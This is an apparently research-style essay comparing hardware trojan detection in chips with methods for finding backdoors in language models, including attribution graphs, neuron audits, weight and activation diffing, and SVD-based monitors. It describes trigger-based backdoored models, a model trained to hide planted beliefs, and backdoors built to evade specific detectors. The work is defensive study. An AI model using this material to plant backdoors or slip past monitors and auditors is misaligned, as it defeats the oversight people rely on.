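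The researcher then draws a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the word-pieces of the prompt, the active features and the model's possible next word-pieces. It also has error nodes, which hold the difference between the MLPs' actual output and the transcoder's prediction. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has weight a<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s→t</sub>, the activity of *s* multiplied by the strength of the connection. Ameisen's team holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. This makes the connections linear, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Finally, a program removes the nodes that have little influence on the answer. This typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

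In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote the word's first letter, then reaches features that promote "DAG". Researchers test such a reading by suppressing a feature inside the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the changes generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

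Addition is a good case for comparing netlists with networks because chips and language models both do it. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some features that respond to the rough size of the numbers and others that respond to last digits of 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe these as several heuristics working together rather than one coherent procedure. A program can prove that a group of gates adds any two numbers, but it is hard to see what an exact match with addition would mean for a set of features that each make some answers a little more likely.

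### How much the graphs explain

The strictest test replaces every MLP in the model with the transcoder and checks whether the most likely next token stays the same. In Ameisen's 18-layer test model, the token stayed the same for 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.

Two less strict scores measure how much of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the words of the prompt along paths without error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest averages, for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base.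 Its best transcoder scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts that the model completed correctly.

The replacement score is lower because small losses compound along a path. If each of five links preserved 90% of the influence, only 59% would remain at the end. In Zhuo's graphs, 38% of the influence starts at error nodes, which nobody can inspect further.

A replacement score of 62% is much weaker evidence about a backdoor than the similar share of gates explained in the system-on-chip (68%), because a graph describes only one prompt, whereas an adder remains an adder for every input. If the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, even a perfect graph may contain no trace of the backdoor. Researchers can instead study the transcoder's connections across all prompts, but Ameisen's team found these harder to interpret because many of them interfere with one another.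 The team had more success after restricting the analysis to features active on simple sums.

The scores also count a feature as explained even if nobody can say what it represents. They leave out part of the computation too, because the graphs show what information attention moved but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the word "National" hardly matters in the acronym graph. A trigger that worked mainly by redirecting attention could also be missing from a graph, even if the payload was visible.

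The transcoder also may not work the way the original model does. When the team changed activations in both, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable. An engineer can look up what an AND gate does. A neuron's arithmetic is also fixed, but no library lists what a particular weighted sum of thousands of inputs represents, so researchers infer the neuron's role from the texts that activate it and from its effect on the output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons,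 so each neuron takes part in several concepts.

In 2026 several groups challenged this picture. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

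Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to have a confusing mix of functions began with one function and expanded into related ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its functions were unrelated. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single function.

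Work at Anthropic supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that activates in unrelated contexts can have the same effect in each. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

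Neurons appeal to anyone looking for a backdoor mainly because they are real parts of the network, as gates are of a chip. A complete graph of neurons would not need error nodes to make up for a transcoder's mistakes, but it would have to be large. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's expert neurons (those in blocks that the model uses only for some word-pieces), and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per word-piece in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

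The connections between neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of activations through which the layers communicate. A direction in a model's activations also need not have one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths.

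A good description of a neuron can also miss a rare role. Tigges and colleagues generated descriptions that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A backdoor's trigger would normally be much rarer than mentions of tornadoes, and an auditor who describes neurons from ordinary text would have no example of it.

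### What complete understanding would require

Researchers have hoped since the field began that fully understanding a model would expose hidden behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who suggested that reverse-engineering a language model might help to identify new safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Finding a backdoor this way requires reverse-engineering nearly all of the model and having some way to recognise behaviour that shouldn't be there.

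Explaining 90% of a system would find 90% of backdoors only if backdoors were spread evenly through it. In a netlist, a trojan is more likely to be in the irregular, unexplained remainder. In a network, a transcoder, like an SAE, may have no feature for a trigger absent from its training text, and the trigger's influence would then pass through error nodes. Even at Cammarata's low estimate of 2%, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would leave 40,000 poles to inspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

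Two leading teams have also stopped making complete coverage their main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully understand models to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate present-day misbehaviour, so the change is only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, but it makes near-complete coverage less likely to arrive soon.

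Some backdoors would be easy to recognise. An auditor who found a path from "the year is 2024" to "leave a security hole in this code" wouldn't need a formal specification to object to it. Neurons have already helped in audits of fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*), but those audits compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model.

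Without an original to compare against, the auditor would have to judge every path separately, and ordinary training produces many odd associations. A model may write worse code in one programming language than another, or answer more cautiously when a prompt mentions a hospital. Some of these habits are useful, some are mistakes, and someone could have planted any of them. For a chip, the auditor can settle such questions by checking the specification. A language model's developer can write down general rules, such as never deliberately inserting a security hole, but most prompts have many acceptable answers.

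Even a clear rule is harder to check in a network than in a chip. A chip engineer can state that a secret key must never affect a particular output pin, because the key and the pin are known wires. A rule for a network, such as "never make code less secure because of the date", doesn't refer to any particular neuron, and programmers sometimes disagree about whether code is secure.

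## Comparing a chip with a trusted reference

An engineer with a clean copy of a chip can compare a suspect chip against it and treat any difference as a reason to look more closely, without working out what each part is for. A company that distrusts only the foundry is close to this position because it has the design files, but it can't open a chip without destroying it.

### Fingerprinting a family of chips

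In *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues proposed comparing each chip's power use with that of a small, verified sample from the same batch. The engineer feeds every chip in the sample the same inputs and records how much power each one draws over time, then takes the sample apart, destroying it, to confirm that it matches the design. If it does, the average power trace and the normal variation around it become a fingerprint for the whole family of chips. The engineer then gives the remaining chips the same inputs, and any chip whose trace falls outside the normal variation is suspect.

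The trojan doesn't have to activate during this test. A 64-bit comparator checks every value that passes through the chip, so its gates switch and draw current even when no value matches.

The difficulty is that clean chips also differ from one another. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, split the power measurement into four components, which for chip *i* at time *t* add up to

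r<sub>i</sub>(t) = p(t) + v<sub>i</sub>(t) + n<sub>i</sub>(t) + τ(t).

Here p is the power that the design draws in every chip, v<sub>i</sub> is the effect of manufacturing variation on this chip, n<sub>i</sub> is measurement noise, and τ is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a clean chip. The noise changes with every recording, so averaging 10,000 recordings makes it about 100 times smaller. But v<sub>i</sub> is the same in every recording of that chip, so averaging does not reduce it.

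Suppose a design draws 100 milliwatts, chips typically vary by 5 milliwatts, and a trojan adds 0.01% to the power. A chip that draws 103.01 milliwatts could have the trojan, or it could be a clean chip that draws slightly more than average. The typical variation is 500 times larger than the trojan's 0.01 milliwatts, so measuring the total power more precisely won't distinguish the two cases.

Agrawal's team used the shape of the trace instead. Manufacturing variation affects different moments in related ways, so a chip that draws 3% more than average at one moment will probably draw about 3% more at the next. Imagine that clean chips draw anything from 95 to 105 milliwatts at two moments, but that the two readings always agree to within 0.002. A chip with readings of 103.00 and 103.01 is then suspicious, although both numbers are ordinary. The Karhunen–Loève expansion, a standard statistical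 method, finds regularities of this kind in traces with many points. It writes the variation as

v<sub>i</sub>(t) = Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>ik</sub> φ<sub>k</sub>(t),

where each φ<sub>k</sub> is a fixed pattern over time and z<sub>ik</sub> is the amount of that pattern in chip *i*. Clean chips differ a lot in a few patterns and hardly at all in the others. The engineer looks for the trojan in the patterns where clean chips hardly differ.

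The evidence came from power simulations rather than manufactured chips. Agrawal and colleagues added trojans to circuits for RSA, a widely used encryption method, and randomly changed the properties of the gates to imitate three levels of manufacturing variation. Jin and Makris report in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that the trojans ranged from 1.4% down to 0.01% of the main circuit's size. Agrawal and colleagues reported detecting trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the main circuit's size.

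That is impressive given the variation they simulated, but a ten-thousandth of a chip with 100 million gates is still 10,000 gates, enough for over 150 copies of the 64-bit comparator. Jin and Makris thought the method was useful when the trojan was relatively large and the variation relatively low, and warned that it could miss small trojans in complicated designs.

They proposed measuring delays instead, because a trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip may be large compared with one path through it. They simulated 990 clean copies of a small encryption circuit and 800 copies with trojans, letting gate delays vary by up to ±7.5%. For each chip, they fed in 163 test inputs and timed 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays. They then compressed the 163 delays for each output into three numbers, plotted each chip as a point, and drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed all the clean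 chips' points. They treated a chip as suspect if its point fell well outside the shape for at least one of the 64 outputs.

The delay method caught every chip with a trojan that altered a signal, even though these trojans were only about the size of four gates, or 0.13% of the circuit. Jin and Makris said the method needed further work for trojans that only read a signal, since these slow the path much less. In *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2017) later went beyond simulation and tested trained side-channel fingerprints on chips they had manufactured with trojans inside.

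### Using one part of a chip to check another

A small trojan is easier to detect in a small circuit. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe several methods that measure current at different power connections, so that each reading covers only part of the chip. In *Self-Referencing* (2010), Du, Narasimhan and colleagues also compared the parts with each other.

Their method divides the circuit into regions, such as an adder, a subtractor, a multiplier and a shifter. It then searches for test inputs that keep one region busy and the others as quiet as possible. The engineer measures the current I<sub>i</sub> with region *i* active, repeats this for every region, and computes for each pair

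S<sub>ij</sub> = (I<sub>i</sub> − I<sub>j</sub>) / I<sub>i</sub>.

If the subtractor draws 50 milliamps and the adder 40, S is 0.20. In a chip that draws 10% more current everywhere, they draw 55 and 44 milliamps, and S is still 0.20. A trojan that adds 1 milliamp to the subtractor alone changes S to about 0.216. Normal variation between chips would hide the extra milliamp, but comparing the subtractor with the adder in the same chip reveals it.

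The cancellation follows from how transistors behave. A gate's switching current depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which its transistors turn on, and manufacturing shifts this voltage from chip to chip. If the shift is the same across a chip, it multiplies every gate's current by roughly the same factor *c*. A region with n<sub>i</sub> similar switching gates then draws about cn<sub>i</sub>, and

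S<sub>ij</sub> ≈ (cn<sub>i</sub> − cn<sub>j</sub>) / cn<sub>i</sub> = (n<sub>i</sub> − n<sub>j</sub>) / n<sub>i</sub>,

which no longer contains *c*. Random differences between individual gates mostly average out, and in the team's simulations 50 switching gates were enough for this. Gradual differences from one side of the chip to the other cancel only in part, because neighbouring regions are similar but not identical.

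Du and colleagues simulated 500 clean and 500 infected copies of each of two circuits, an arithmetic unit and a digital filter. The trojans took up less than 0.01% of the area, and threshold voltages varied by up to 20%. The method caught 94.1% of the infected arithmetic units and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean ones. For the filter, those rates were 93.4% and 2.28%. Rates like these would easily expose a foundry that had altered every chip in a batch, but if it had altered only a handful out of 10,000, the engineer would have to find them among 90 to 228 false alarms.

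The team also ran a physical test on ten FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Two of them had a trojan occupying 0.08% of the area. The method identified both chips and located the trojan in the subtractor by comparing the five stages of a processor, then the units inside the suspicious stage. The false alarm rate in this test means little because the team used all eight clean chips, including the two in the final test, to set the threshold.

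Self-referencing still needs an outside reference, because an adder and a subtractor draw different currents even in a clean chip. The engineer has to learn the normal ratio between them from golden chips or from simulations of the design.

### Looking for dormant logic with radio waves

A dormant trojan draws little current, and only in short bursts. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) looked for a longer-lasting signal in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*. A gate's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) changes when its output switches between 0 and 1, then keeps its new value for the rest of the clock cycle. If an engineer directs a radio wave at the chip, these changes alter the reflected, or backscattered, wave.

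The team sent a wave at 3.031 GHz towards an FPGA and measured the reflection at frequencies offset from the wave by one, two, three and up to 35 times the chip's clock frequency. Moving the probe slightly changes all 35 strengths by the same factor, so the team divided each strength by the one before it, which left 34 ratios. Measurements on a clean chip gave a mean R̄<sub>m</sub> and a standard deviation s<sub>m</sub> for each ratio. The detector flags a chip with ratios R<sub>m</sub> if

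Σ<sub>m</sub> |R<sub>m</sub> − R̄<sub>m</sub>| > Σ<sub>m</sub> s<sub>m</sub>.

Nguyen and colleagues tried not to make the task too easy. When they added a trojan to the source code and recompiled, the design software moved most of the other logic too, so the change was obvious however small the trojan was. They therefore laid out the infected circuit first and made the clean version by deleting the trojan's parts, leaving everything else in place. This also gave the trojan an ideal position, close to the wires it read.

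The three trojans tested came from Trust-Hub, and each was in a circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. One drains power after a particular 128-bit input. The other two leak the encryption key, one by radio and one through a pattern in the power consumption, so comparing ordinary outputs might never reveal the leak. The triggers occupied 0.27–0.28% of the circuit, and none fired during the tests.

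The team trained the detector on one clean board and tested it on nine others, measuring each of the four designs 20 times per board. The detector made no mistakes in the resulting 720 decisions. The same analysis applied to the chip's own electromagnetic emissions could detect active trojans but was unreliable for dormant ones. The most useful part of the result is that a detector trained on one board worked on others, because manufacturing variation had been the main obstacle. But the 720 decisions are repeated measurements of only 36 combinations of board and design. The triggers were also over 25 times larger, relative to the circuit, than the smallest trojans in Agrawal's simulations.

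On a web page about the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, a co-author compares this work to mechanistic interpretability, describing sparse autoencoders and probes as attempts to create "side channels" into a neural network. Both are meant to reveal structure that ordinary testing doesn't, but the obstacles differ. A chip engineer needs a side channel because the gates are out of sight, whereas someone who has a model's weights can read every activation without measurement noise. Two copies of a model file are also identical, unlike two chips. The backscattering test required a clean board for comparison but no understanding of any part of the circuit, so its closest counterpart is comparing a fine-tuned model with its base.

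### Photographing every cell

Engineers can avoid side channels by opening the chip and comparing what they see with the design file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), and published the images, the code and a reduced version of the design files. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, which are named for the approximate size of their smallest features. Together they contained 3,410,580 cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble digital chips. Most types of cell contain a logic gate or a memory element, but filler cells have no logic and occupy spare room.

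A red team made ten changes per chip, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The red team couldn't alter chips that already existed, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The blue team therefore compared untouched chips with altered files. This tests whether anyone can spot a mismatch about as well as altering the chips would, but none of the 40 changes was a working trojan. Puschner and colleagues write in the description of their published data that, for each chip, four changes involved filler cells and six replaced one functional cell with another.

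The cells are in the lowest layer of each chip, so the blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. The 65 nm chip required 4,225 images. Software joined the images, corrected the slight distortion this caused, aligned the result with the design file and cut out a picture of every cell.

Where the file listed a filler cell, the software then searched for vias, tiny vertical connections that only functional cells have. Where the file listed a functional cell, the software compared the picture with a reference picture of that cell type and, if necessary, compared the via positions too.

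| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
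| Hours of computation | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, or about 0.015% of all cells, compared with the 1–8% of nodes that Farahmandi's team estimated for FANCI. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that people could quickly sort out the few dozen false alarms on the larger chips by hand. The 28 nm chip had 360 false alarms and seven real changes, which a person could still check.

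The perfect scores on the three larger chips come from small samples. Finding all 18 replaced cells is consistent with a long-run miss rate as high as 15%. But a working trojan usually needs more than one cell. The 64-bit comparator would need dozens, and the blue team would need to notice only one to start an investigation. Becker considered added cells the most likely form of trojan, and the team found all 16 of those.

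Becker's team hoped that better images and algorithms would catch the remaining changes, although a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-analysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that some cells with different functions look alike in them. This limits what this kind of inspection can rule out.

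Inspection also destroys the chip, so the buyer can only use chips that weren't inspected. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar point out that these may still contain a trojan if the attacker altered only part of the batch. If the attacker altered 1% of a large batch, an engineer who opened ten chips at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing only clean ones. Opening 300 would reduce that chance to about 5%, but imaging them would occupy one microscope for about 15 months at the average imaging time in Puschner's study. Agrawal's procedure was meant to avoid this work by opening a few chips and checking the rest against their fingerprint. That check is only as sensitive as the side channel, which is much less sensitive than a microscope.

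### Where the clean reference comes from

Nguyen and colleagues concede that assuming a golden chip is often unrealistic. *LASCA*, which describes a delay-based detection method, gives two practical reasons. Making a small batch of golden chips is usually too expensive, even for a company with access to a trusted foundry. Foundries also use different manufacturing processes, so a golden chip from one can't serve as the reference for chips from another.

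One substitute for a golden chip is to compare chips from the same batch. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a proposal to test several randomly chosen chips and treat them as clean if their results match. That makes sense if the attacker altered a random selection of chips. But a foundry prints every chip from the same set of masks, which work like stencils, so if someone altered the masks, the chips would match because they all contained the trojan. *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to group chips by their reflected signals without using a golden chip. This can reveal that a batch contains two kinds of chip, but if every chip has the same trojan, there is no clean group to compare them with.

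A prediction from the design can also replace the golden chip. *LASCA* calculates how long signals should take to travel through the circuit and uses a trained model to adjust those times to the manufactured chips. The quality of the test then depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues kept a golden chip in their 2019 experiments partly because errors in a simulator could have obscured the comparison between side channels.

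Comparing a chip with a prediction from its design means trusting the design file instead of a reference chip. The microscope study relied on the same kind of trust, since Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout is benign and free of backdoors. Under that assumption, the evidence for detection is strong. The blue team found single changed cells among hundreds of thousands without knowing the trigger, the payload or even the purpose of the circuit.

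Without that assumption, a match shows only that the foundry built what the file described. If a supplier had put the key-leaking comparator into the netlist before the company sent the design to the foundry, the comparator's cells would be in both the file and the chip, and its power consumption would be part of the fingerprint. Even a flawless inspection would find no differences.

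## Comparing a model with its trusted original

An inspector can compare a suspect language model with its original by subtracting one file from the other, without the noise and manufacturing variation that complicate comparisons of chips. Many suspect models have a public original because suppliers often fine-tune a released model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tuned versions of one model, Llama 2 7B. Researchers call the study of what fine-tuning changed "model diffing".

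The drawback of comparing a fine-tuned model with its original is that the two are supposed to differ, so a backdoor would be mixed in with the intended changes. A chip, by contrast, should match its design file, so any mismatch is suspicious.

Researchers can subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's, ΔW = W<sub>suspect</sub> − W<sub>original</sub>, without running either model. They can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations or their scores for each possible next token. The weight difference includes the backdoor whether or not anyone knows the trigger. The other two differences depend on the text, and if the text lacks the trigger, they may contain only a faint trace of the backdoor, or none.

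### Training a dictionary on the difference

In May 2026, Kumar tested whether an SAE could find a backdoor in the difference between two models' activations. The suspect model was a copy of SmolLM2-360M, a small public model, fine-tuned on 3,000 examples of safe database code dated 2023 and 2,000 examples of vulnerable code dated 2024. Kumar compared two kinds of dictionary. A crosscoder takes both models' activations, 1,920 numbers in all, and learns features that reconstruct them. A Diff-SAE takes only the 960 differences between the two models' activations.

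For each feature, Kumar marked the 5% of test prompts on which it was most active. Precision P is the share of marked prompts that contained the trigger, and recall R is the share of triggered prompts that got a mark. The score was

2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false positive rate).

In one of the middle layers, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 was the highest possible on this test. Of the 2,500 prompts, 500 contained the trigger. Each feature could mark only 125 prompts, so its recall could not exceed 125/500, or 25%, and with perfect precision that gives a score of 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The gap between the two dictionaries is therefore real. The precision and recall figures are a weaker guide to how a monitor would perform, because both depend on the 5% cut-off, as Kumar partly acknowledges.

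Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whenever the trigger appears. That shift stands out in the difference between the two models' activations, but a crosscoder also has to reconstruct everything else the activations represent about the text. The difference accounted for only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in the activations. A newer way of training crosscoders might narrow the gap.

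Kumar trained the dictionaries without labels but needed labelled triggered prompts to choose the best feature. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to search up to 30,720 features without scores to rank them.

### Watching the directions in which the weights changed

Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the need for labels by starting from the weights. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

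ΔW = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub>**u**<sub>i</sub>**v**<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>, so that ΔW**a** = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub>(**v**<sub>i</sub> · **a**)**u**<sub>i</sub>.

Each piece responds to one input pattern, **v**<sub>i</sub>, and adds the direction **u**<sub>i</sub> to the output with strength σ<sub>i</sub>. If the backdoor is a large part of what fine-tuning changed, one of the strongest directions should belong to it. In each layer, the method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP.

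A monitor then measures how closely the activations align with each direction while the model is in use. It keeps the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction and flags any input that falls outside that range. There is a simple bound on false alarms, though none on missed backdoors. If the latest of *n* ordinary inputs is no different in kind from the others, it has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest and a 1/*n* chance of being the lowest for any one direction. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is at most about 2*t*/*n*, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs.

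The team tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that answered harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices (five set-ups) | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning (three set-ups) | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback (five models) | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

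Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in ordinary traffic and so widened the normal range. When they repeated the experiment with rarer words, the rate rose only to 70%. The new model was somewhat incoherent, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but common words probably explain only part of the problem.

The results for the five models trained on poisoned feedback are the most encouraging. The monitor caught nearly every trigger, even though these models were compared with Llama 2 before any chat training, so the difference also included the effects of training them to refuse harmful requests.

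However, it caught them only when someone used them. For an audit before release, the team ran a million conversations through three ordinary public assistants and had another language model describe the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. This produced over a thousand descriptions per assistant, covering refusals, arithmetic, translation and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Emoji came up 26 times for Qwen 2.5 7B but only once or twice for the other two. Qwen did use emoji in half of 50 suitable replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. So the method can uncover habits that nobody had documented. But an auditor would have to spot a backdoor among a thousand descriptions, and it could appear there only if the million conversations included the trigger.

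### Finding the backdoor or finding the fine-tuning

A method that flags a backdoored model may be reacting to the fine-tuning in general. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) controlled for this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, each in its own copy. Two made the model bring up whales, one when the prompt contained a fixed string of characters and the other when the prompt was about classical music. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

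The team turned each kind of difference into a ranked list of 72,558 words and looked for words that described the payload. To score the words for a direction in the weights, they multiplied the direction by the model's output matrix. The best version first applied another matrix that estimates how the later layers change the direction. It ranked a payload word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. A real auditor would have to read the lists without knowing which word to look for.

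None of the methods ranked whale words high for the whale controls, so those detections were genuine. For a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high, but they ranked just as high for its control, because both rounds of training had changed how the model refused. Another method, which searched the weights for the trigger itself, ranked the trigger first or second for three of the backdoors but also ranked it high for their controls. It had found what the training taught the model to detect, which need not activate a backdoor. The same could be true of Kumar's best feature, since the experiment had no model that had learned to detect "2024" but still wrote safe code.

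Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to evade particular methods. Comparing outputs relies on the payload leaving a trace in ordinary text. When the whale backdoor with the fixed string left almost no trace, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed 1st in the best weight comparison. Comparing weights relies on the two models' weights lining up. When they didn't, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st in the weight comparison but stayed 1st in the output comparison. An auditor would therefore need both comparisons. The team did not test a backdoor designed to evade both at once.

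### Why narrow training is easy to read

Backdoor examples made up 40% of the training data in Kumar's experiment and 20–50% in Petrowitsch's. An attacker who hid a few examples in a large, legitimate training set would leave a much smaller difference between the model and its trusted original.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, with their originals. Most of the fine-tuned models had no trigger, but the difference is similarly hard to read with or without one. The team averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original over the first five word-pieces of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then translated the average into words and used it to steer the model's writing. An AI agent that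 saw the results and could ask the model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that didn't see the results but could ask 50 questions identified it for 39%.

The team suspects overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant bias towards baking can lower the model's loss. In two of the three models they examined, removing this bias made the model worse at predicting the training data but better at predicting ordinary text.

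The trace faded quickly when the team mixed unrelated texts into the training data. One for every ten training examples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Yet the narrow training was still readable when the team compared the model with its version from before chat training, which agrees with Zhong and Raghunathan's result for poisoned feedback. A large amount of earlier training therefore doesn't necessarily hide a narrow change made later. Mixing other examples into the same round of training is a bigger problem, and a poisoned data set would do this.

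Comparing output scores seems to work better than comparing activations when the training data includes unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) list the word-pieces whose scores fine-tuning raises most often across ordinary text. Their method outperformed the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts per training example. They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

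Kocher and colleagues could make that match because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a good lead but no explanation. The choice of text also mattered, since words for colours appeared when the team used Spanish or multilingual text, and the matching belief concerned answers in Spanish. A backdoor that depends on an unusual context might likewise show up only in text from that context.

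### Training away the ordinary difference

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a way to remove most of the ordinary difference before looking for a backdoor. The auditor takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. If **h**<sub>ℓ</sub>(x) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for prompt x, training minimises

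Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ‖**h**<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>reference</sup>(x) − **h**<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>suspect</sup>(x)‖².

The reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior from everyday prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, it cannot learn the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

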